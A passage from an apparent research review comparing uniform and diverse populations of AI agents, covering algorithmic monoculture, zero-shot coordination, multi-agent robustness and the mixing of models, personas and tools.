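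In an invented example of what can go wrong, three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking is either exactly right or exactly backwards. Each firm's own ranking is right 60% of the time, independently of the other's, and the tool is right 75% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the tool |
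|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 4.46 | 4.03 |
| Firm uses the tool | 5.53 | 4.25 |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and each ends up with 4.25 instead of 4.46. One of them hires the best candidate 75% of the time when both use the tool, compared with 84% (1 − 0.4²) when they rank separately, because then they both miss the best candidate only if both rankings are backwards.

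The trap exists only if the tool is slightly better than the firms. If it were right 80% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it, and if it were right 70%, a firm whose competitor used it would do better to keep its own ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version that holds under two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurately the firms rank candidates on their own, there is a more accurate tool that both will adopt and that lowers the total value of the people they hire.

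The loss from sharing a tool may be tiny. In one case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared tool and 0.552 without it. In another, the total falls by about 4%, although the researchers can also construct cases in which the total turns from positive to negative. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in hiring markets of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a quick analogy with farming is not enough to show that shared algorithms are bad.

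An operator who controls all fifty agents can avoid this trap by comparing totals and choosing the better arrangement, but separate companies that each pick the best available model cannot. The harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model arises in familiar conditions, so it is a separate reason to worry about uniformity and doesn't show how uniform populations perform after conditions change.

### Agents that meet a new partner

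In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Some experiments in this field actually change the agent's conditions after training. For example, an agent can learn a cooperative game through self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself, and researchers can then pair it with an unfamiliar partner.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that learn together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Agents from separate training runs may have settled on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that separately trained agents can both single out,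 because the other nine are identical.

Other-Play is a training method that randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary conventions. The researchers tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The card colours are interchangeable, and the maximum score is 25. Some agents also practised predicting whether their own cards were playable.

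| Training method | Score with usual partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four kinds of agent did about equally well with their usual partners, so the scores in the second column did not predict those in the third. Other-Play also did better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

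This is good evidence that agents trained only with copies of themselves can fail badly with unfamiliar partners. It is weaker evidence for diversity, because the more diverse pair, two agents with different conventions, scored 2.52, while two copies of the same agent scored 23.97. Hu and colleagues also trained agents in a population, but those agents did not do well with unfamiliar partners either.

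In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had more success with a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, in which two players make and deliver soup. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each one at the start, halfway through and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 saved versions, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. For comparison, they trained another agent with only the 32 finished versions. The table gives average deliveries with partners that neither agent had trained with.

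| New partner | Trained with all 96 | Trained with the finished 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 fully trained partners already had different conventions, so most of the extra benefit came from practice with less skilled partners. Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement. In a study with 114 people, participants made more deliveries when teamed with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained in other ways, and they preferred it as a partner.

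Fictitious Co-Play produces a single agent. Fifty copies of it would be a uniform population, but they should cope much better with unfamiliar partners than fifty copies of a self-play agent. Varied experience during training may therefore protect agents even if they end up identical.

Later studies suggest that the experience need not come from varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Jha and colleagues made a self-play agent work better with new partners by training it in many environments. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues write that adding more varied partners often fails to give reliable results. They had more success blocking off parts of the environment during training. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), agents with ordinary training did about as well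 with new teammates as agents that had practised with a rotating set of partners. Self-play agents therefore do not always fail with new partners.

Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners can also make them perform worse with familiar ones. In three-player Hanabi, agents from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) scored 20.52 with copies of themselves and 20.41 with separately trained partners, while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. An operator who is sure that the agents will only work with the partners they trained with would do better with Other-Play.

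These tests usually pair agents from the same code with different random starting points, which might overstate how well agents that haven't trained together cooperate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this with 11 implementations of Other-Play for the game Yokai. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. This suggests that using the same code did little to inflate the scores, although the researchers tried only one game.

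### Teams that meet a disturbance

The experiments closest to the proposed test are in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024). An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In these experiments, homogeneous agents share one policy, while heterogeneous agents can have different ones. The paper measures a team's diversity as the average distance between the actions its members would choose in the same situation.

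In simulated five-a-side football, both kinds of team trained against the same hand-written opponent, and the best team of each kind learned to score in nearly every match. These two teams then played each other 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, had the ball more often, and spent more time in the other team's half.

Both teams started with equal results and faced a new opponent, as the test requires. But they played each other, so they did not face the same opponent. Only one team of each kind took part, so even 10,000 matches are little evidence about other teams. Matches could end in a draw, so the share of wins alone does not give the margin of victory.

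In another version, the players had different bodies: a big, slow goalkeeper, medium defenders and small, fast attackers. They trained from a fixed formation, then were tested starting in a randomly ordered line. Players on the diverse teams kept their roles. Players on the homogeneous teams had been inferring their roles from their starting positions, so they all behaved the same way after the change. The homogeneous teams clearly failed in the new conditions, but the diverse teams had also been better before the change.

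A third experiment followed two joined agents of different sizes as they passed through two gaps.

| Training round | Change | Homogeneous agents | Heterogeneous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both gaps wide | Learn the task | Learn the task |
| 100 | One gap narrows | Succeed about half the time | Succeed about half the time |
| 100–700 | Gap stays narrow | Do not recover | Learn to send the larger agent through the wider gap |
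| 700 | Gap widens | Recover | Keep succeeding |
| 900 | Gap narrows again | Fail as before | Keep succeeding |

The first disturbance hurt both kinds of agent equally. The diverse agents could behave differently from one another, but they had learned to act alike because the task did not yet require anything else. Their advantage came from learning a new division of labour and keeping it after the gap reopened. By the second disturbance, the narrow gap was familiar. The experiment is therefore evidence that diverse agents recover better and remember what they learned, but not that they resist a surprise better.

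Agents that share a policy can still act differently if they receive different information. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) found that the advantage of separate policies shrank as agents could see more of their surroundings, because identical agents could then see one another and go to different goals. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, four agents had to search four corridors for food. Giving each homogeneous agent its own number let them take different roles, but they learned more slowly than agents with enforced diversity and ended up performing worse. Operators can easily give copies of a language model different instructions, so a shared base model may be less limiting than a shared policy was in these experiments.

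### Language-model agents under shocks and attack

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents traded one asset for 100 rounds. All the agents in a market ran on the same model. They saw the price and a noisy estimate of the asset's true value, and they traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The true value changed suddenly twice, from 100 to 120 and later to 90.

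The uniform populations coped well. The price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of AI agents among the traders rose. When every trader was an AI agent, the average gap was 1.33 with a small Gemini model, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all smaller than with random traders alone.

Every agent then received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With AI agents making all the trades, the average gap grew to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. If the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100, an agent that believes the comments thinks the asset is worth only about 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price the right way, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

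The agents failed together, but the shared comments may have mattered more than the shared model. Every agent read the same comments, which made false claims and told them to trade on the lower value. In Ross and colleagues' mathematical account, mixing model families removes the errors shared within each family but not the errors that come from shared information. They did not run a market with mixed models, so the experiment does not show how much mixing would help.

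Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, did test groups of agents running on different models. In their hiring experiment, four agents scored job applicants over five rounds and read one another's assessments. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers withdrew the instruction. The same happened when each of the four agents ran on a different model, regardless of which model received the biased instruction.

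They found a similar pattern in code. Feedback from reviewing agents cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds became more common in the code the reviewers approved. Mixing models did not prevent this either. The main comparisons do not match mixed and uniform teams for ability, so mixing might have reduced the harm somewhat. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that using models from different developers makes a team safe from a bad member.

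Different models can also fail together without any contact. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), each agent ran a simulated company for 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when business conditions turned bad. Most agents still had only about the $15 million they started with, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had built up as much as $100.2 million and survived. An operator who gave one company to each model would have had at least one company survive, though fifty copies of that small model might have done better. The crucial difference was its habit of saving, which an operator who tested the agents only in good times might have judged wasteful.

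None of these experiments includes every part of the test.

| Experiment | Equal results beforehand | Uniform and diverse groups compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, Bettini and colleagues | Yes | Yes, one team of each | New opponent |
| Two gaps, Bettini and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but both acted alike at first | Narrower gap |
| Hanabi, Hu and colleagues | Nearly | No, only training methods | New partner |
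| Market, Ross and colleagues | Not tested | No | New values, false comments |
| Hiring, Ganesh and colleagues | Not matched | Yes, by mixing models | Biased agent |

### Joint failures in deployment

There are few documented cases of deployed AI agents failing together after a change in conditions. In one small case, Carlini's 16 agents all got stuck on the same bug once they moved on to the Linux kernel. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but those algorithms were not language-model agents.

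*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a much larger scale, from 4 million job applications by 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the outcomes adversely affected Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. This is a serious harm, but it arose in ordinary use, so it does not show what would happen to such a system in unfamiliar conditions. It also does not show whether a mix of vendors would have treated these applicants better.

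### When one model succeeds on new problems

A uniform population built on a very capable model can succeed on unfamiliar problems, including ones that nobody has solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a single unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

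A success rate of about 9% is excellent for finding proofs, because one correct proof settles a problem for good and a failed attempt uses little more than computing time. The same rate would make an agent that books flights useless. The low rate is acceptable only if correct proofs can be told apart from failed ones. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). A checker also makes agreement between agents unnecessary, since one correct proof counts even if every other attempt fails.

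Separate attempts also help, because a mistake on one problem need not spoil the work on another, and agents that work alone cannot persuade one another to drop a good idea. The traders in Ross and colleagues' market also decided separately, but they all read the same false comments and had no reliable way to check them.

One model can still solve only a limited number of problems, however many attempts it makes. Suppose that on each attempt it has a 0.1 chance of solving any of ten problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the other 90. With 50 attempts at every problem, it would solve 9.95 on average, and further attempts could add almost nothing. Now suppose a second, equally able model can solve a different ten. If each model makes 25 attempts at every problem, the average rises to 18.6. If the second model can solve only the same ten as the first, including it doesn't raise the average.

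OpenAI's results do not show which of these cases applies, because the company did not release a comparison with an equally able mixture of models. A different approach might solve many of the remaining problems or none of them. An operator may also have to choose between a strong uniform population and a weaker mixed one. If a change in conditions lowers the strong population's success rate from 90% to 70% and the weaker one's from 60% to 55%, the strong population loses more but is still the better choice.

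Mathematics is also a special kind of unfamiliar condition, because each problem was new but the rules of proof stayed the same, and the model's task from the start was to search for an answer. The firm's price-collecting agents would be in a similar position only after they had detected that their method had failed. They could then search for a fix and check it against the prices on a shop's page.

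## Do different models, prompts and tools give agents useful differences?

Agents that are copies of one model may all miss the same fix. An operator can vary them without any training by giving some a different base model, persona, set of tools or starting information. Yang and colleagues make the strongest case that such changes help more than adding agents, reporting that two diverse agents did as well as sixteen identical ones.

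### Information and effective channels

Their theory measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the answer is certain. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z₁ to Zₙ the agents' outputs. The outputs' usable evidence is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about the answer:

I(Z₁…Zₙ; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z₁…Zₙ).

Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the agents' usable evidence cannot exceed H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the answer left after reading the question. If four answers are equally likely, even a hundred agents can supply at most 2 bits in total.

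How fast a group approaches the limit depends on how much its outputs overlap. If agents answer separately, and their outputs are independent once the question and the correct answer are fixed, output i adds

I(Zᵢ; Y | X) − I(Zᵢ; earlier outputs | X).

The first term is the evidence the output would carry alone, and the second is its overlap with what earlier agents wrote.

Yang and colleagues' model assumes that the answer depends on independent pieces of evidence, and that each effective channel reveals any given piece with probability α, the complementarity rate. All K channels therefore miss a given piece with probability (1 − α)^K, so on average at most that fraction of the initial uncertainty remains.

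With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 0.49 of the initial uncertainty, and eight leave at most about 0.06. The guaranteed gain from each added channel shrinks from 0.30 for the first to 0.025 for the eighth. Sixteen agents that amount to one channel may leave 0.70 of the initial uncertainty.

The formula guarantees a minimum, and Yang and colleagues compare designs by their minimums. They use a simpler and looser bound, e^(−αK), which ranks the design with the larger αK higher. Ten channels with α = 0.1 therefore rank above one channel with α = 0.9, because their αK is 1.0 against 0.9. But under the original formula, the ten channels leave at most 0.35 of the uncertainty, compared with 0.10 for the single channel. Even this tighter bound cannot show which design is better, because a design with a low guarantee may do much better than that guarantee.

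### Estimating K without the answers

K depends on the correct answer, so nobody can calculate it while the agents are working. Yang and colleagues estimate it with K*, the Vendi score of the agents' written reasoning, computed from the similarity between embeddings.

K* can be used to rank groups, but its value is not really a count of channels. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it averaged about 1.2 for identical agents and 1.5 for the most diverse groups, although groups had up to 16 members. It can also rank sources of diversity wrongly. With voting on ARC, different personas raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while different models raised K* by only 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas may change the wording of an answer more than the method, and embeddings are poor at telling the two kinds of change apart.

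Across all the experiments, K* correlated with accuracy at 0.39. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers calculated K* from correct outputs only, and they conclude that variety among correct solutions drives performance. Part of the 0.54 correlation may be automatic, because an accurate group has more correct outputs to compare and K* tends to rise with the number of items.

### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

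The main experiments used three small open models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, either by majority vote or after four rounds of debate.

| What differs between agents | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debate | Agents needed to match sixteen identical ones (voting, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16, 16 |
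| Personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8, 12 |
| Models | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4, 4 |
| Models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2, 2 |

Personas raised accuracy by about half a percentage point when all the agents ran on one model, but by more than five points when the group mixed models. In one of the paper's most striking results, personas raised the accuracy of a mixed group of eight agents on GSM8K from 90.5% to 93.7% with voting and from 75.4% to 85.7% with debate. Even with personas, debate was less accurate than voting without them.

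The diverse pair's lead over sixteen identical agents, 67.7% to 65.3%, is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. When chance breaks ties, the expected accuracy of two voters is the average of their individual accuracies, however different the voters are. Combining two votes therefore cannot explain the lead unless the tie-break was better than chance or some agents gave no usable answer. The sixteen-agent score is also an average over all three models, including the weakest, whereas a pair can leave the weakest out.

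Results for each model on one benchmark, Formal Logic, allow a fairer comparison. With voting, the diverse pair got 48.4% and the best group of sixteen identical agents got 44.4%, a difference of five questions out of 126. With debate, the pair scored lower, 38.9% against 44.4%. Yang and colleagues also report that mixed groups using debate beat the best single-model group by up to 14 points. With voting, and personas in both groups, the mixed group led by an average of only 1.6 points across five group sizes and trailed at two of them.

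The Formal Logic test was repeated with two newer closed models. GPT-5-mini scored between 0% and 6% without personas and between 35% and 55% with them. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the scores without personas probably reflect a breakdown, such as answers in an unreadable format, more than a lack of diversity. For GPT-4.1-mini with personas, debate accuracy fell from 50.8% to 42.9% as the group grew from two agents to sixteen.

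### Several models or several samples from the best one?

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) helped make mixing models popular. In its system, several models write answers and an aggregator model combines them. Using only open models, the system beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses to everyday instructions with reference answers.

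Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the benefit of combining answers from different models came from the differences between the models or just from having several answers. They took six models that each won between 25% and 53% of comparisons on AlpacaEval alone. Combining one answer from each model won 59.1%. Combining six answers from the best model, with the same aggregator, won 65.7%.

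They then tried 13 mixtures of three models, where each model specialized in one of three benchmarks. The same aggregator produced all the scores below, except those for single answers, which don't need one.

| Benchmark | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Best model, six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
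| MATH (competition problems) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. On mathematics, combining six answers from the specialist also did worse than a single one, probably because the aggregator was weaker at mathematics than the specialist. When the specialist was also the aggregator, the score was 69.8%.

Adding weaker agents to a majority vote can make the group less accurate than its strongest member, even when their errors are independent. Suppose a strong agent is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two weaker agents join it. If each weaker agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time, because the weaker agents sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority reaches 83%. The weaker agents improve on the strong agent's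 accuracy only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. Three copies of the strong agent would score between 80%, if they always made the same mistakes, and 90%, if their mistakes were independent.

Li and colleagues found that diversity helps when quality stays the same. Across about 70 mixtures per benchmark, a one-standard-deviation rise in the members' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same rise in the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. But choosing different models often lowers quality too much for the extra diversity to make up for it.

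Mixing models is most likely to help when the operator does not know which specialist a question needs. Li and colleagues built such a task by pooling questions from the three benchmarks. Two of the 13 mixtures beat six answers from the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. With 13 mixtures tested, margins this small could easily be due to chance.

Combining models works better when they are equally able, though their individual scores don't fully predict how well they will combine. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on MMLU. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, which was higher than six answers from Qwen (69.0%) but lower than six from Llama (71.3%). In another test, adding Llama's answers to thirty from Qwen raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model that scored 5 points lower reduced it by more than 1.5 points.

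A study of more recent models found similar results. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 on three hard science benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. They used eight methods to form pools of different sizes, then chose a final answer by routing each question to one model, by voting or with a judge model. Larger pools more often had at least one member with the right answer. However, the chosen answers were usually less accurate than those of the pool's best member, and this gap tended to widen as the pool grew.

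Combining repeated answers from the best model still improved its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 29.4% of the time with one answer and 32.2% with a vote over five. A judge that picked among one model's five answers reached 36.5%.

Selecting for diversity tended to bring in weak models, because a model that fails on easy questions has an unusual pattern of errors. The pool of three with the most varied errors included the smallest model of all, with 2 billion parameters; the largest had 1.6 trillion. Specialist labels did not help either. A chemistry model and a cosmology model did worse in their own fields than the general Llama model of the same size.

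Pools of models from a single family did best, though often this only meant losing the least from voting. Marjanović and colleagues take this as a sign that there can be too much diversity. But the two families that sometimes gained from voting, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3, had only two models each, so small pools may explain part of the result.

Marjanović and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Yang and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Yang and colleagues mixed three models of similar size and mostly compared the mix with an average model. Marjanović and colleagues mixed models of very different ability and compared the mix with the best one, which is a stricter test. An operator who can identify the best model in advance should use that stricter test.

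### Personas that collapse

Personas avoid the problem of weak members, since every agent can run on the best model. But most of a persona may have no effect on the agent's behavior. Agents with very different descriptions can then behave in much the same way, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

They built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play each one. The agents answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. For the questionnaire, the researchers had answers from 2,058 people in the United States, and they compared the populations on three measures:

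- Coverage is the share of real respondents who have at least one simulated persona close to them.
- Clustering is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the population forms tight clumps.
- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions neighbouring members differ. Personas strung along one winding line could pass close to most people and still have a complexity near 1.

| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
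|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama is the same Llama model after further training on literary characters, which evidently narrowed its range of answers. On a five-point scale, 84% of its answers were "3". MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, produced a varied population that hardly overlapped with real people. Much of that variety was also noise, because 83% of the variation in style in its self-introductions was between samples of the same persona.

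Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only a little, and both stayed far below the human level. Following the personas more closely did not help either. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest fidelity score, personas with high and low levels of a trait were 13.7 standard deviations apart, while real groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. The design may have caused some of this clustering, because the researchers gave each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait, while real people are not limited to three levels.

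A persona's details had little effect on the agents' decisions. This matters more for exploration than whether the agents resemble the American public, since agents looking for fixes don't need to. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral judgements. The effect of personas also depended on the task, since CoSER-Llama gave the most varied answers to the moral scenarios, so an operator cannot assume that personas that worked on one task will work on another. Xiao and colleagues did not test the largest closed models, which might use more of each description.

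Two smaller tests found little or no benefit from personas. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 1,200 agents spread across 24 personas judged the sentiment of city images. Agents with the same persona agreed closely, but the most common answer from five runs without a persona was at least as good as theirs. *MARS* (2025) gave reviewing agents roles such as "conservative" and "aggressive" and found no benefit, apart from a marginal one on MMLU. The model's own randomness already varied the reviews, and aggressive reviewers found fault with correct answers.

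Yang and colleagues recommend personas that encourage different valid methods, such as algebra and geometry. This seems more promising than inventing characters, because a method changes what the agent does next, while a detail such as a hobby may not.

### Different tools

Tools change an agent's methods more directly, because an agent that can run code can check a calculation that another has to work out in text. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran one model as 15 agents with different strategies. Some only reasoned in text, some wrote and ran code, some searched the web, and some combined these. After each round, every agent read all the answers and tried again. The model decided when to stop, and the agents then voted.

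The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last three methods used nearly the same amount of computing, and all had access to code and search.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA (graduate-level science) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 21.6% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote | 28.4% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method, best agents only | 29.3% | 85.5% | 94.7% |
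| TUMIX | 32.3% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

TUMIX also differs from the other methods in its rounds of sharing, so a second comparison, which fixed the number of rounds and answers, is more informative. The researchers used 15 kinds of agent once each, three strong kinds five times each, or one strong kind 15 times. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, both the average score and the chance that at least one agent was right rose with the number of kinds, though the gains became negligible beyond about 12.

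This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who got better results by sampling the best model repeatedly. The results probably differ because every TUMIX agent ran on the same strong model, so varying the agents lowered quality very little. In another test, groups with code only, search only or both had similar scores in the first round, but the group with both more often had at least one correct answer and had a higher average score in later rounds. The 15 agents also had different prompts, so the tools may not explain all of the benefit.

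The group still failed to use many of the correct answers its agents found. For at least 65% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, at least one agent found the right answer, but final accuracy levelled off at about 34%. As the agents read one another's work, they sometimes dropped correct answers, so the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell.

The firm's agents could easily use the same approach. One could read the code of a shop's page, another could look at an image of the page, and a third could search for a public data feed. If the shop has hidden its prices from programs that read the code, fifty agents using that method will all fail to find them, even if their personas differ.

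### Different information

A web search also brings in facts that other agents lack, which a persona cannot do. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if agents have no private evidence about the answer beyond what they all share, discussion cannot create any. Extra agents may still help, because a model rarely works out everything its input implies, and another attempt may find something the first missed.

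The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so H(Y | X) in Yang and colleagues' formula is strictly zero and no evidence is missing. For such problems, their "channels" make more sense as different ways of working out the answer.

When agents do hold different facts, the possible benefit is much larger. Suppose three agents each see a different tossed coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One agent can only guess, as can two agents that share what they saw, or a thousand agents that all see the same coin. If all three agents share what they saw, they can work out the answer with certainty.

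Agents often fail to combine what they know. Researchers test this with Hidden Profile tasks, which *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts from social psychology. Every agent gets some shared facts and some that no other agent has. A single agent with all the facts can solve the task, but no agent can solve it from its own share alone. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates on such tasks with an open model, the groups did worse than guessing among the four options and worse than a control group whose messages had mismatched content.

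If all the facts fit into one agent's input, the operator should therefore give them all to that agent. Giving agents different information is more useful when it leads them to work on different parts of the problem and each can succeed alone. Carlini's agents started to make progress again once they encountered failures in different files, and none of them had to combine what the others knew.

### Which difference to try first

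| Difference | Best evidence that it helps | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 6 points over an average small model (Yang and colleagues) | Often loses to repeated answers from the best model |
| Personas | 5 to 6 points in groups that already mix models (Yang and colleagues) | About half a point with one model; agents ignore most details |
| Tools | 2 to 3 points over the best agents' repeated answers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (TUMIX) | Prompts varied too; the group loses correct answers |
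| Information | Proof that it can add what copies cannot (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi) | Agents fail to combine their facts |

The gains in the table are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies, a group of agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the group's advantage disappeared when the single model could also give several answers.

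On current evidence, giving agents different tools is the best option to try first, because it has beaten a strong baseline without requiring a weaker model. A second model is worth adding if it is about as good as the first and succeeds on different cases. Average scores don't show which cases each model solves. Suppose the firm tests three kinds of agent on ten shops that have already rebuilt their sites. Kind A fixes shops 1 to 7, kind B fixes shops 1 to 6, and kind C fixes shops 6 to 10. B scores higher than C, but adding B to A fixes no more shops, while adding C fixes the remaining three.

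## Can training and selection keep agents different?

The firm can add kind C to its team only if someone has made such an agent, and ordinary training does little to produce one. In cooperative reinforcement learning, developers often give all the agents one neural network and one team reward. The network learns from every agent's experience, so training is fast. But agents that share a network and observe the same thing will act the same way, apart from chance.

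Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents that each had to reach a different goal. Both agents could see both goals but not which one was theirs. When they shared a network, they learned to stop halfway between the goals.

Giving agents separate networks lets them behave differently but doesn't guarantee that they will. In a game of tag, two chasers shared a reward for touching a fleeing agent. Even with separate networks, both ran straight at it, just as chasers with a shared network did. This is probably because running at the target helps no matter what the other chaser does, while waiting to cut off an escape route helps only if the other chaser drives the target that way.

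### When does a task reward difference?

On some tasks, a team gains nothing from having different agents. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* identifies the tasks where it does gain, for teams whose members divide their effort among several goals. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two goals, A and B. The table gives the team's reward under four rules.

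| What the agents do | Reach at least one goal | Half the reward for each goal | Reach both goals | Both agents at the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both split their effort equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One goes to A, the other to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agents that must act alike cannot use the bottom row. Letting them differ raises the best possible reward from 0.5 to 1 when the team must reach both goals, or when it earns half the reward for each goal. It adds nothing under the other two rules.

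Each rule has an inner function, which turns the agents' efforts on a goal into a score for that goal, and an outer function, which combines the scores into the team's reward. When the team has to reach both goals, the inner function takes the larger of the two agents' efforts, because one agent is enough to reach a goal. The outer function takes the lower of the two scores, because the team can't neglect either goal.

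Whether agents score higher by acting differently depends largely on the inner function. Suppose it gives a goal a higher score when the same total effort is divided more unequally among the agents. If two agents each split one unit of effort equally between goals A and B, both scores rise when one agent switches to working only on A and the other only on B, because each goal still receives one unit of effort but now from a single agent. The exception is a task where the best uniform plan already puts all the effort into one goal, as when reaching either goal is enough.

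If spreading effort on a goal more equally across agents never lowers that goal's score, keeping the agents different has no advantage, because the operator can replace every agent's plan with the team's average plan without lowering any score.

If an operator rewards a team for its members' average score, a uniform team can therefore do as well as any other. Rewarding a team for the number of shops that at least one agent fixes would give the agents a reason to divide the work.

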